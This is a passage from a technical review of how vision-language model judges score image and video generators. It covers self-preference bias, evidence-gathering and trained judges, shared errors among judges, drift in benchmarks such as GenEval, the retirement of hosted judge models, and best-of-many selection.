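The evidence of self-preference is weaker for generated images. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to judge generators that combine several reference images. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 remained the top three when the researchers rescored the images with GPT-5.4, while three other generators changed places. The researchers conclude that the judges' preference for generators from their own developer had a limited effect. But Gemini had written the checklists for both judges, and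 each judge shared a developer with at least one of the top three generators. A large gap in quality between generators could also hide a moderate preference.

The recordings in *The Single-File Test* don't settle whether a judge favors its own model family either. Gemini wasn't told which model had made each page. In all 11 experiments where it rated Gemini's pages higher for overall performance, the human evaluator agreed. Gemini gave its own family a larger advantage on following the prompt, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

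*UniVBench* argues that self-preference shouldn't affect video judges. The argument may apply to images too, but it is weaker when the judge and the generator share a base model or training data. Koyama and colleagues reduced this bias in caption scores by combining several models into one judge. A developer comparing image generators can do the same, or choose a judge whose maker has no generator in the comparison.

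## Judges that gather evidence and judges trained to grade

When a general-purpose judge miscounts objects or overlooks a misspelt sign, a developer can make it collect evidence before it answers, for example by marking every object it counts. Code can then compute the score from that evidence. Alternatively, the developer can train a VLM on graded outputs.

### Marking the evidence before answering

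*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) introduces an evidence-gathering judge for 801 prompts that the best image generators usually fail. Each prompt contains a difficult constraint that people can check by eye, such as a compass needle that points at the setting sun. Claude Opus 5 wrote a separate evaluation program for each prompt from the researchers' instructions.

One prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131. The program judges an image in five steps:

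1. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers easy questions, such as whether the top faces of the dice are clearly visible. A single "no" ends the evaluation with a score of 0.
2. The judge locates the dice, and the program draws a box around each one.
3. Gemini checks whether each box contains a die. If the boxes are wrong, the program tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. Gemini reads the number on each die, and the program saves it with the position and size of the box.
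5. A Python script counts the dice, adds the numbers and compares the results with 23 and 131.

To answer "Do these dice sum up to 131?" directly, Gemini would have to find 23 objects, read them all and add them up in a single step. The question would also reveal the expected total. In the five-step version, the model only inspects the image and the code does the arithmetic. For the compass, the program extends the line of the needle, outlines the sun and calculates whether the two meet.

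The researchers' rules for writing these programs forbid telling the box-drawing step how many objects to expect, and rule out any question that a VLM could answer from general knowledge without the image. Both rules should help prevent errors like counting four legs on a five-legged dog. However, the programs can skip the marking steps for counts of ten or fewer, such as a dog's legs.

To test the judge, 41 annotators answered 365 of its questions about images from five generators. Three annotators answered each question without seeing the judge's answers. On 117 hard questions that needed marked evidence, Gemini agreed with the annotators' majority on 80 (68.4%) when it answered directly and on 107 (91.5%) when it had to mark the evidence first. The model was the same in both cases, so the procedure accounts for the drop from 37 disagreements to 10.

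The judge and people agreed on pass or fail for 95.3% of the 365 questions, and kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.91. The judge failed 13 of the 187 items that people passed (7%) and passed 4 of the 178 that people failed (2%). This strictness is typical of all-must-pass scoring, which compounds the judge's errors. A judge that reads each die correctly 99% of the time reads all 23 dice correctly 79% of the time.

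The agreement figure doesn't show that the programs contain the right questions, because the annotators answered those same questions. The choice of prompts adds to this concern, because Hu and colleagues kept the ones on which the judge scored five generators badly. A faulty program that rejects correct images would make its prompt look hard, so it could pass this filter. The researchers did spot-check the programs.

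The opening questions carry a risk too, since one wrong "no" reduces the image's score to 0. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) uses a similar gate to grade written descriptions of images. A description scores 0 if it gets any essential fact wrong. Otherwise, its score depends on details that models often miss. In *GenOlympiad*, Gemini's answers differed from people's on 5.3% of the easy questions. The researchers' instructions allow a general check of the scene only when later steps depend on it, because such checks tend to reject the most accurate images of an unusual subject.

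If the judge can't mark the evidence, perhaps because the dice overlap, the program withholds the task from scoring instead of counting it as a failure. This avoids unreliable scores but makes generators harder to compare. Weaker generators had far more tasks withheld, with a rank correlation of −0.92 between the withheld rate and the score. If a generator passes 10 of 100 tasks and the program withholds 20 that it would have failed, its reported success rate is 12.5% instead of 10%.

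Nano Banana Pro had the highest strict score of the image generators, at 23.9%. The strict score requires every hard question to pass. GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9%, and 14.2% on a second set of images it generated. GPT-6 Astra, which drew its pictures by writing code, scored 40.5%, but its pictures got a lower aesthetic score than GPT-Image-2.5's.

### Close-ups, text and video

A judge can also gather evidence by enlarging part of an image. In an example from *Q-Probe* (2026), the judge first gives an image a score of 4.5 and identifies complex textures in the background. It then crops and enlarges that area, finds blocky compression artefacts and lowers the score to 2.5. *Q-Probe* concerns technical quality, but a judge could inspect the small print on a flyer in the same way.

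Enlarging text doesn't help if the model corrects the spelling as it reads. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriPhy*, warn that a VLM may read the malformed words "Stly your" as "Style your", which is what the prompt asked for. Their video judge therefore uses text-recognition software that returns the letters as they appear, and code compares them with the prompt. *RewardHarness* (2026), a judge for image edits, also has a text-reading tool, but the sample question for it is whether the text is spelled exactly as "begging". Asking the tool to transcribe the text without giving it the expected word would be safer.

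*VeriPhy* plans its checks from the prompt before it receives any frames. It can then call separate tools to track objects, count them, measure motion and depth, read text or detect sounds. To check the order of two events, for example, the judge first confirms that both happen. In one recorded run, it placed the first event between 1.62 and 1.67 seconds and the second between 2.33 and 7.96 seconds, and code worked out the order. Each claim ends up supported, contradicted or unknown. The video fails if any claim is contradicted. If none is contradicted but at least one is unknown, the judge abstains.

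Xu and colleagues tested the system on 149 videos in which a person had recorded 304 flaws.

| Judge | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| *VeriPhy* | 228 (75%) |
| One prompt to the same VLM, Qwen3-VL | 222 (73%) |
| A list of yes/no questions to the same VLM | 164 (54%) |

With all its planning and tools, *VeriPhy* found 228 flaws, only six more than a single prompt did. The comparison also favours *VeriPhy*, because 83 of those flaws were found only when a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, overruled Qwen3-VL. Tools played a small part. In the plans for 22 videos that the researchers inspected, only 27 of 233 claims called for a tool. Counting did rely on a tool, but it had the lowest success rate, with 18 of 37 flaws found.

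Gathering evidence probably helped more in *GenOlympiad* because its questions require counting and geometry, which marking breaks into easy steps. In the *VeriPhy* videos, the most common flaw was an action or event that didn't happen as described, which a VLM can often detect from the frames alone.

The test can't measure false alarms, because every video had at least one flaw. About three quarters of *VeriPhy*'s 871 findings matched no recorded flaw, though the single annotator for each video may have missed some flaws. The researchers also developed the system on these videos, so it may do worse on others. Its clearest advantage is that it provides the measurements, frames and rule behind each verdict, so a person can check them.

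Returning to particular frames helps a judge catch brief events. *PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated video of someone stirring sauces, where the spoon jumps to a new position between 1.50 and 1.62 seconds. The paper's evidence-gathering judge, built on Claude Sonnet 5.5, scans an overview of the whole clip and can then examine any part at the full frame rate.

This judge works through a rubric that the researchers fixed before generating any videos. In one prompt, someone turns a key switch and a desk lamp lights up. If the lamp lights but the desk beneath it stays dark, the video fails a check of "major" severity, and code limits its physics score to 3 out of 5. If nobody turns the key, the judge marks the related physics checks as "not shown", and the missing action lowers the separate score for matching the prompt.

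The "not shown" answer matters because 25% of the videos never showed the requested event. Earlier methods still gave these videos a physics score, which was often high because a nearly still scene breaks few physical laws. The generator LTX-Video-2B left out the event in 44.5% of its videos. Earlier methods would have ranked it above two generators that beat it on physics when the event was shown.

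### Training a judge from grades

In *T2I-Eval-R1*, Ma, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained open VLMs with grades but no written explanations. Their main training set has 36,000 examples, each with a prompt, an image and a reference score from 0 to 10. The score is for the whole image, its appearance, its objects' attributes or the relations between objects. A second set has about 35,000 pairs of images that people had ranked.

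The training method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several evaluations of the same image, each with its reasoning and a score. Training then makes the evaluations that earn above-average rewards more likely. The reward depends on how close the score is to the reference:

reward = 1 − 2 × |predicted score − reference score| / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

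If the reference score is 7, a prediction of 8 earns a reward of 0.8 and a prediction of 3 earns 0.2. With an all-or-nothing reward, which treats both predictions as equally wrong, the rank correlation with human ratings of overall quality fell from about 0.58 to 0.47.

The best version reached a correlation of 0.587 on overall quality, compared with 0.557 for the best judge that used GPT-4o. It did better than the GPT-4o judges on relations between objects and slightly worse on appearance. All the automatic judges were far below the 0.869 correlation between human annotators. On images from TIFA's benchmark, the judge had to rate faithfulness to the prompt, a criterion not used in training. A version trained on both sets reached 0.704 there, compared with 0.695 for VQAScore, which uses a single yes/no question.

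Zhang and colleagues trained their judge, *MINOS*, on written evaluations as well as scores. They asked GPT-4o for ten evaluations of each output, each with a score from 1 to 5. If the output had a human score, they kept an evaluation with the same score, or dropped the output if there was none. For other outputs, they treated GPT-4o's most common score as correct. After they evened out the distribution of scores, 57,000 examples remained. Only about 21,000 of these had human scores, and about 10,800 concerned generated images.

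The researchers first trained Qwen3-VL-8B to reproduce these evaluations. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. Each of the 5,800 training pairs combined a retained evaluation with one whose score differed from it by at least two points.

Over 16 datasets, *MINOS* had an average Pearson correlation with human scores of 0.423, up from 0.384 for the model it started from. GPT-4o reached 0.442 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.415. But on the two datasets of generated images, the correlation fell slightly after training, from 0.389 to 0.360 on one and from 0.616 to 0.602 on the other. The training improved only its grading of text about images, which made up most of the training data.

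### Trained judges and frontier models in 2026

The strongest trained judges of 2026 are about as good as frontier models from the same period that weren't trained to grade, and sometimes better. *RubricRM* (2026) trained 9-billion-parameter judges that write criteria for each image generation or editing task. Chen and colleagues trained PhyRubric-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter video judge, on labels from their evidence-gathering judge. The table compares these judges with frontier models. MMRB2 and EditScore's benchmark test whether a judge prefers the same outputs as people, and the *PhyRubric* figures are Pearson correlations with human scores.

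| Test | Trained judge | Untrained frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| MMRB2, generated images | *RubricRM*: 72.0% | Gemini 3 Pro: 74.4% |
| MMRB2, edited images | *RubricRM*: 75.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 74.9%; GPT-5.4: 68.5% |
| EditScore's benchmark, edited images | *RubricRM*: 85.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 81.6%; GPT-5.4: 74.6% |
| *PhyRubric*, video matches prompt | PhyRubric-Judge: 0.61 | Gemini 4 Argon: 0.60 |
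| *PhyRubric*, physics | PhyRubric-Judge: 0.32 | Gemini 4 Argon: 0.31 |

The figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from *Think Before You Score* (2026), so the two judges in the first row may have had different instructions. That study trained another 9-billion-parameter judge from a Qwen3.5 model. The first stage of training raised its MMRB2 score on generated images from 59.4% to 65.8%, the same as GPT-4.1's.

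On edited images, the trained judge beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by half a point on MMRB2 and by four points on EditScore's benchmark. Google and OpenAI have since released Gemini 4 and GPT-6, which may erase that lead. Both benchmarks also measure which output people prefer, which a judge can often predict from image quality without noticing that the output fails a requirement.

PhyRubric-Judge matched a newer frontier model, but neither is reliable on physics. Both had a weak correlation of about 0.3 and an AUROC of 0.68 for distinguishing physically plausible videos from implausible ones. Training still made a large difference, because the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B had a correlation of 0.02. The judge that Zhu, Zhu and colleagues trained to detect video artefacts outperformed much larger untrained models.

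The test may slightly favour PhyRubric-Judge. People made the human labels by checking verdicts from the same evidence-gathering judge that had labelled PhyRubric-Judge's training videos. If they sometimes accepted a wrong verdict because it was already filled in, PhyRubric-Judge would gain an advantage over Gemini.

A developer can also use human grades without training a model. *AtelierEval* (2026) gives a general-purpose model a memory of graded examples, which helps it tell good images from perfect ones. The memory raised GPT-5.2's rank correlation with experts from 0.56 to 0.79. GPT-5.4 reached 0.81 with the same method, close to the experts' own 0.83.

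### Several judges and shared errors

Hu and colleagues repeated their human study with GPT-5.6 and GPT-4.1 in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each pair of models agreed on 96.7% to 97.6% of the 365 questions, so the choice between these models hardly affects the results, though agreement doesn't show that their answers are correct.

Gemini disagreed with people on 17 questions but with GPT-5.6 on only about 12, so the two models gave the same answer on at least five of the 17. If both models disagreed with people equally often, they shared about 11 of those errors. Two judges this accurate with independent errors would disagree with each other on about 32 questions, rather than 12. Shared errors are unsurprising because the models answer the same questions about the same images, and a half-hidden die, for example, is hard for all of them to read.

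Judges can also agree on how generators rank but disagree on how good their outputs are. In *Blending Concepts* (2026), a test of visual metaphors, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B ranked 11 generators almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.991 on multiple-choice questions and 0.936 on scores from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4's 1-to-5 scores tended to be somewhat higher, and the matching rankings can't show which model's scores were closer to people's.

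Shared errors limit the benefit of voting. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If several judges are each right 90% of the time and always make the same errors, their majority vote is also right 90% of the time. Asking a single model repeatedly is close to this case. When Hu and colleagues took a majority vote over three answers to each easy question, agreement with people rose only from 94.7% to 95.3%. If the errors had been independent, it would have risen to about 99%.

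Weak judges can make a panel worse than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors, a majority vote is right only 79% of the time. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4o read reviews from several VLMs before making a final decision, and found that adding reviews from unreliable judges did not necessarily improve the result. One of the judges, Video-LLaVA, gave nearly everything about 4 out of 5, so its reviews contained little information.

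In Liu and Zhang's experiment, the judges graded written answers about videos. The experiment checked their grades against a debate between language models that had reference answers, rather than against human ratings. The problem should still apply to generated videos, because a judge that gives every video the same score can't help a panel tell them apart. Liu and Zhang suggest choosing judges for each kind of question based on measured reliability. A developer could do this with a small set of human labels, and also check whether the judges get the same items wrong.

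### Cost, transparency and unfamiliar generators

Gathering evidence takes a lot of compute. The *GenOlympiad* judge calls a VLM 59.5 times per image on average, or about 48,000 times to test one generator on every prompt. DEPICT needs only about 13 passes per image. A trained judge can grade an output in one response, but training it first requires collecting grades.

The two approaches can also be combined. Chen and colleagues found their evidence-gathering judge impractical for general use because it needs repeated tool calls and a new rubric for each prompt. They used it once to label 3,788 videos, then trained a second judge on those labels. The trained judge needs only the prompt and 16 evenly spaced frames, which are about 0.3 seconds apart in a five-second clip. If the spoon changes position between frames, the trained judge might not be able to tell whether it jumped or moved quickly.

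Marked evidence is easier to check than a written explanation. If the dice program reports a total of 130, a person can look at the numbered boxes and find the die the model misread. A trained judge's explanation may sound convincing even if it didn't determine the score. It also isn't always more useful than an untrained model's. When annotators compared explanations from *T2I-Eval-R1* and *VIEScore*, they preferred *VIEScore*'s in 21% of cases and *T2I-Eval-R1*'s in at most 14%, and most of the rest were ties.

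A trained judge may also learn the typical faults of the generators in its training data and miss those of new ones. Researchers trained PhyRubric-Judge on videos from four generators and tested it on those four and six others. On the six new generators, its correlation with human scores fell from 0.62 to 0.59 for prompt match and from 0.35 to 0.29 for physics. The correlation for physics also fell, from 0.18 to 0.11, for Qwen3-VL-32B, which was not trained to grade, so the new generators' videos may be harder to judge.

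The result is encouraging, but two of the six unfamiliar generators are closely related to ones used in training. New subject matter caused a larger drop in one case, where removing all mechanics videos from the training data lowered the judge's correlation on the physics of mechanics videos from 0.37 to 0.28. A developer who uses a trained judge on a new generator or a new kind of task should compare it again with human labels, and with a frontier model that hasn't been trained to grade, on the same outputs.

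## Ageing benchmarks and replaced judge models

Benchmark drift is the loss of agreement between a fixed automatic judge and people as generators change. It differs from saturation, where generators do so well on a test that it can no longer distinguish between them. It also differs from a change in the judge, such as a new model version, which can alter the scores of unchanged images.

| Problem | What changes | How to recognise it |
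|---|---|---|
| Benchmark drift | The generators' outputs | The judge agrees with people less on new outputs than on old ones |
| Saturation | The generators' success rate | People pass nearly every output |
| Judge change | The judge's model, instructions, input processing or scoring rule | Verdicts on stored outputs change |

### How GenEval drifted

GenEval, the 2023 benchmark that checks images with an object detector, is a well-documented example of an ageing benchmark. When it came out, its results matched human judgments on 83% of a set of test images, and on 91% of those where all the annotators agreed. It became a standard test, and developers often reported gains of 2 to 3 points over earlier generators.

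In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues compared it with people again, using eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. Each generator made one image for each of the 553 prompts, and six also made a second set from prompts that a language model had rewritten to add detail. Three annotators checked whether each image matched the original prompt, and the majority decided. This produced 23,226 annotations. The table gives scores out of 100.

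| Generator | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
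| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's scores for the two oldest generators were within about 3 points of human scores. Its score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points too low, an error several times larger than the gains developers were reporting. GenEval also ranked Gemini third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, while people ranked it first.

GenEval's low scores hid the fact that the benchmark was saturated. With rewritten prompts, people gave Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scores between 94.8 and 96.7, so the benchmark had little left to measure. GenEval scored them between 79.6 and 87.2, implying that even the best model failed about one prompt in eight. It also put Qwen-Image 7.6 points ahead of Flux.1-dev, although people scored Flux.1-dev slightly higher.

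Part of the growing gap could have appeared even if the detector's error rates had never changed. If the detector passed 80% of correct images and 19% of incorrect ones, Stable Diffusion 2.1 would score about 45, because its false passes and false fails nearly cancel out. Gemini would score about 76, because it makes few incorrect images and so has few false passes to offset its false fails. Both figures are close to the real scores.

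But the same error rates would have given Qwen-Image a score of about 75, not the 81.4 it received. People rated Qwen-Image and Gemini almost equally, so the detector must have made different errors on their images. Its accuracy therefore depended on what the images looked like as well as on how many were correct.

### Why newer images confuse an older judge

GenEval's detector learned from COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. The detector recognised Stable Diffusion 2.1's image of "a dining table" with a confidence of 0.91. But it labelled the dining table that Bagel drew three years later as a bench, so GenEval failed that image for having no dining table.

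The prompt "toothbrush above a bus" caused a similar mistake. Bagel drew the toothbrush in the right place, but the detector labelled it a bird. COCO's toothbrushes tend to be in bathrooms or people's hands, while its birds are often in the sky. Older generators often failed to draw such a scene, so the detector's weakness mattered less.

VLMs learn from far more varied images than COCO's, but they can drift too. Kamath and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen's VLM, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. With VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, each VLM agreed well with people on images from generators released before it and less well on images from later ones. The decline began after each VLM's own release date, which suggests unfamiliar images were at least part of the cause. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, which would make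 any judge less accurate.

Soft-TIFA, which combines answers to separate questions about each detail, declined less. Kamath and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images disrupt answers to short questions less than answers to long ones. The table shows each method's AUROC for separating correct from incorrect images on GenEval 2.

| VLM | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 87.0% | 93.0% |
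| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 90.6% |

VQAScore loses 5.4 points when it uses the oldest Qwen model instead of the newest, while Soft-TIFA loses only 1.5. A developer who expects to keep a judge for several years therefore has a good reason to ask it small questions, as Soft-TIFA does. GPT-4o is an exception, since it did slightly better with VQAScore. Kamath and colleagues point out that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4o's reported token probabilities represent.

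The 94.5% figure comes from eight generators that all came out before Qwen3-VL, so it doesn't show how well that judge handles images from later ones. Soft-TIFA also has an advantage on GenEval 2 because the same templates produce the prompts and the questions. *DynEval* (2026) tested the metric on other sets of human ratings and found correlations between 0.39 and 0.71. Even on GenEval 2, some kinds of requirement remain difficult to judge. For verbs such as "chasing" and "jumping over", the judge gave Flux.1-dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average score of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0.

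Researchers already use GenEval 2 on newer generators. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) applies it to Qwen-Image-2512, among others, and reports scores from both the official Qwen3-VL judge and InternVL3.5-38B. Both judges answer the same questions, and the study combines each judge's answers in the same way. Disagreement between the judges would be a useful warning of drift, but agreement would be weaker evidence against it, because two VLMs of similar age may misread the same new images.

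### Hosted judges change and disappear

A hosted judge runs on its provider's computers, so the provider decides which versions are available. Developers can usually request a model by a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or by an alias, such as gpt-4o, which points to whichever version the provider chooses. According to a user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, "gpt-4o" points to the August 2024 version, although OpenAI released a newer one that November. If a provider redirects an alias, two papers that name "GPT-4o" as their judge may have used different models.

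Including a date in a model's name prevents this confusion but doesn't keep the model available. The table combines two OpenAI lists, one from August 2026 (*Deprecations*) and one from November. "Deprecated" means OpenAI has announced a shutdown date but the model still works.

| Version | Status in early December 2026 | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Shut down | 17 February 2026 |
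| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Shut down | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Deprecated | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Deprecated | 14 January 2027 |

These dates apply to the API. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026 but did not change the API at that time (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. After the shutdown, most developers won't be able to run the ComfyBench judge as Xue and colleagues published it. A different judge will then score new systems, so their resolve rates won't be directly comparable with ComfyAgent's 32.5% or OmniHarness's 92.5%.

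Newer judge models are also retired quickly. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027, each about 16 months after the date in its name. *VIF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether generators follow visual instructions, came out in September and uses GPT-5 as one of its two main judges. *RS-RIE-Bench* (2026), which tests editing of satellite and aerial images, came out in July and uses GPT-5.1 as its main judge.

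A provider can also change a judge without announcing it. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to detect this and tests it on judges of text. People label a fixed set of outputs, called anchors. The current judge then rescores some of them at regular intervals. The anchors and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test.

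Li also tried the common practice of running a significance test after every new score. It raised a false alarm in 75% of runs where nothing had changed, because each test is another chance to cross the threshold. Li's method uses a test that stays valid no matter how often someone checks the results.

Rescoring a fixed set of anchor images can't detect benchmark drift. If someone had rescored the same Stable Diffusion 2.1 images every month with GenEval's detector, the scores would have stayed the same even as the detector failed on newer images. To detect drift, people also have to label outputs from new generators as they are released.

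### Open-weight or hosted

Kamath and colleagues recommend strong open-weight judges, whose parameters anyone can download and keep, because a researcher can rerun the same model years later. On GenEval 2 this choice does not reduce accuracy, since the open-weight Qwen3-VL agreed with people better than GPT-4o did. But Qwen3-VL is more than a year newer than the original GPT-4o, so the result is weak evidence about how open-weight judges compare with the best hosted ones.

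Comparisons with newer hosted models are mixed. For *Thinking in Pictures* (2026), a test of image generation that requires reasoning, twelve annotators rated outputs on 500 tasks. Scores from the open model Qwen3.5-27B had a rank correlation of 0.700 with the annotators' ratings, and scores from the hosted Gemini 3.1 Flash had one of 0.711. The two judges' rankings of nine generators had a Kendall's tau of 0.833, so if there were no ties, they ordered three of the 36 pairs differently.

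Other studies favour hosted judges, at least for some requirements. In *MDMR-Bench*, three hosted judges agreed with people on about 85% of 5,924 checklist decisions. The open Qwen3-VL-32B agreed on 80%, so it disagreed with people about a third more often. *GenPuzzle* (2026), which asks generators to solve visual puzzles, found Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores significantly closer to people's than those of Qwen3-VL or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 is also hosted, so hosting alone doesn't guarantee a better judge.

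The better choice can vary even within one benchmark. *GRADE* (2026) tests image edits that require knowledge of an academic subject. It compared judges with five experts on 68 samples, and the table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Qwen3-VL-235B, open | GPT-5, hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Subject reasoning | 0.180 | 0.152 |
| Visual consistency | 0.123 | 0.168 |
| Readability | 0.084 | 0.122 |

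An open judge can also be too lenient to separate strong generators. In *VIF-Bench*, Qwen3-VL-32B's instruction-following scores for the four closed generators were within half a point of one another. Scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 both showed a clear gap between generators from different developers, but only GPT-5's scores agreed with human ratings as well as human raters agreed with each other.

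Open weights make results reproducible but don't prevent drift. A saved copy of Qwen3-VL is as fixed as GenEval's detector and may misjudge future images in the same way. Regularly replacing the judge helps a benchmark keep up with new generators, but new scores can then no longer be compared with old ones. A benchmark can get both benefits by using a fixed judge alongside one that is regularly replaced. *VIF-Bench* rescored every output with Qwen3-VL-32B for this reason, and *Orca* (2026), which tests whether a model can predict the visual result of an action, added the open model Gemma 4-31B to three hosted judges.

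Another option is to train a judge and publish it with the benchmark. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained one called Q-Judger for *Qwen-Image-Bench*, using labels from 80 professional annotators from art academies. Its rankings correlated at 0.92 with those of human experts, and anyone can run it offline. The judge comes from the Qwen team, whose own generator came fifth of the 18 it ranked. That result doesn't show obvious favouritism, but an independent check would be more convincing. Q-Judger will also need new labels as generators change.

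The table lists the judges used in a selection of 2026 studies, including *GUI-GenBench* (2026), which tests whether image generators can draw the screens of working software.

| Study | Month | Hosted judges | Open-weight judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GUI-GenBench* | February | GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL-235B |
| Li and colleagues | May | – | Q-Judger |
| *Orca* | June | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Gemma 4-31B |
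| *RS-RIE-Bench* | July | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3.5 | – |
| *VIF-Bench* | September | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| *Thinking in Pictures* | September | Gemini 3.1 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
| *MDMR-Bench* | October | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4, Doubao 1.8 | Qwen3-VL-32B |
| *KnowVis* | November | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5 | – |
| *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* | November | – | Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-38B |

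Six of the nine benchmarks either combine hosted and open judges or use only open judges that were not trained for the benchmark's own scoring. GPT-4o appears in just one. Hu and colleagues chose the older Gemini 2.5 Flash for *GenOlympiad* mainly because it was cheap.

### How to replace a judge

OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement for the remaining GPT-4o versions and advises developers to run typical requests through both models before switching. The recommendation is for general use and doesn't show that the two models judge images the same way.

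Evidence from judges of text shows how different a successor can be. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Each change caused a different problem:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so it changed their order.
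- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though its written reasons were specific to each one.

A general shift in scores is the easiest problem to fix, because a developer can adjust the scale or the pass mark. If the new judge ranks the outputs in a different order, adjusting the old scores can't reproduce the new ones, so the developer has to rescore the stored outputs. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score shouldn't replace the old one.

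Zhang and Yang propose detecting the problem with about 200 calls on a small set of anchors. This test can underestimate a shift. On 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, but on a larger set of proposals the difference was 0.73. A newer model isn't necessarily a more accurate judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax model and found none reliably better than the one before.

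For images and video, a developer can replace a judge in five steps:

1. Save every output, along with its prompt, any source images, the sampled frames and the old judge's full replies. Generators disappear too. OpenAI removed Sora 2 from its programming interface in September 2026, so a researcher who didn't keep its videos can't make them again there.
2. Score the saved outputs with both judges while the old one still works. Keep the instructions, image sizes and scoring rule the same, and run the old judge twice to measure its normal variation.
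3. Count the replies that the software couldn't read. Yang and colleagues warn that the rule for handling them can change the results without any change in the judge's opinion.
4. Check both judges against human labels, including labels for the newest generators.
5. Publish the change in scores for each generator, and name the exact version of each judge.

Suppose both judges score 400 saved images from one generator. The old judge passes 240 (60%) and the new one passes 220 (55%). They disagree on 60 images. Only the old judge passes 40 of them, and only the new judge passes the other 20. People label these 60 images and agree with the new judge on 45. The new judge is therefore right on 30 more images than the old one, which makes it 7.5 percentage points more accurate.

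The other 340 images can't affect this difference, because both judges gave them the same verdict. Both judges may still be wrong about some of them, so people should also label a random sample of these images. *KnowVis* labelled 480 images, about 80 from each of six generators. If a judge agrees with people on 84% of 80 images, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. A sample of that size is enough to detect a failure as large as GenEval's on Gemini, but not a drift of 2 or 3 points.

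Suppose a generator passes 60% of the time with the old judge and 55% with the new one. If its next version passes 58% of the time with the new judge, it may look worse than its predecessor, even though it has improved by 3 points under the same judge. The developer shouldn't subtract 5 points from every other generator's old score, because the new judge may be stricter about faults that only some generators make.

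## Using a judge's score to train or select generators

Developers also use a judge's verdicts to choose the best of several outputs, to revise an output that failed, and to train the generator. All three uses favour outputs that the judge overrates, so the judge's error rate on these outputs may be higher than the rate measured on ordinary ones.

### Choosing the best of many outputs

In best-of-many selection, the generator makes several images for one prompt, the judge scores each, and a program keeps the image with the highest score. This requires no training, and it works if at least one candidate is correct and the judge scores it highest.

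If every candidate is wrong, more candidates only give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it accepts a wrong image 10% of the time. With ten independent candidates, the chance that it accepts at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With 20 candidates, the chance is 88%. If the judge tends to miss the same fault in every candidate, such as a misspelling in tiny text, the chance with ten candidates is between 10% and 65%.

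False passes make up a larger share of accepted images when prompts are hard. Suppose a judge passes 90% of correct images and 10% of incorrect ones. If the generator gets a prompt right half the time, 10% of the accepted images are wrong, but if it gets the prompt right only 2% of the time, about 84% of them are wrong.

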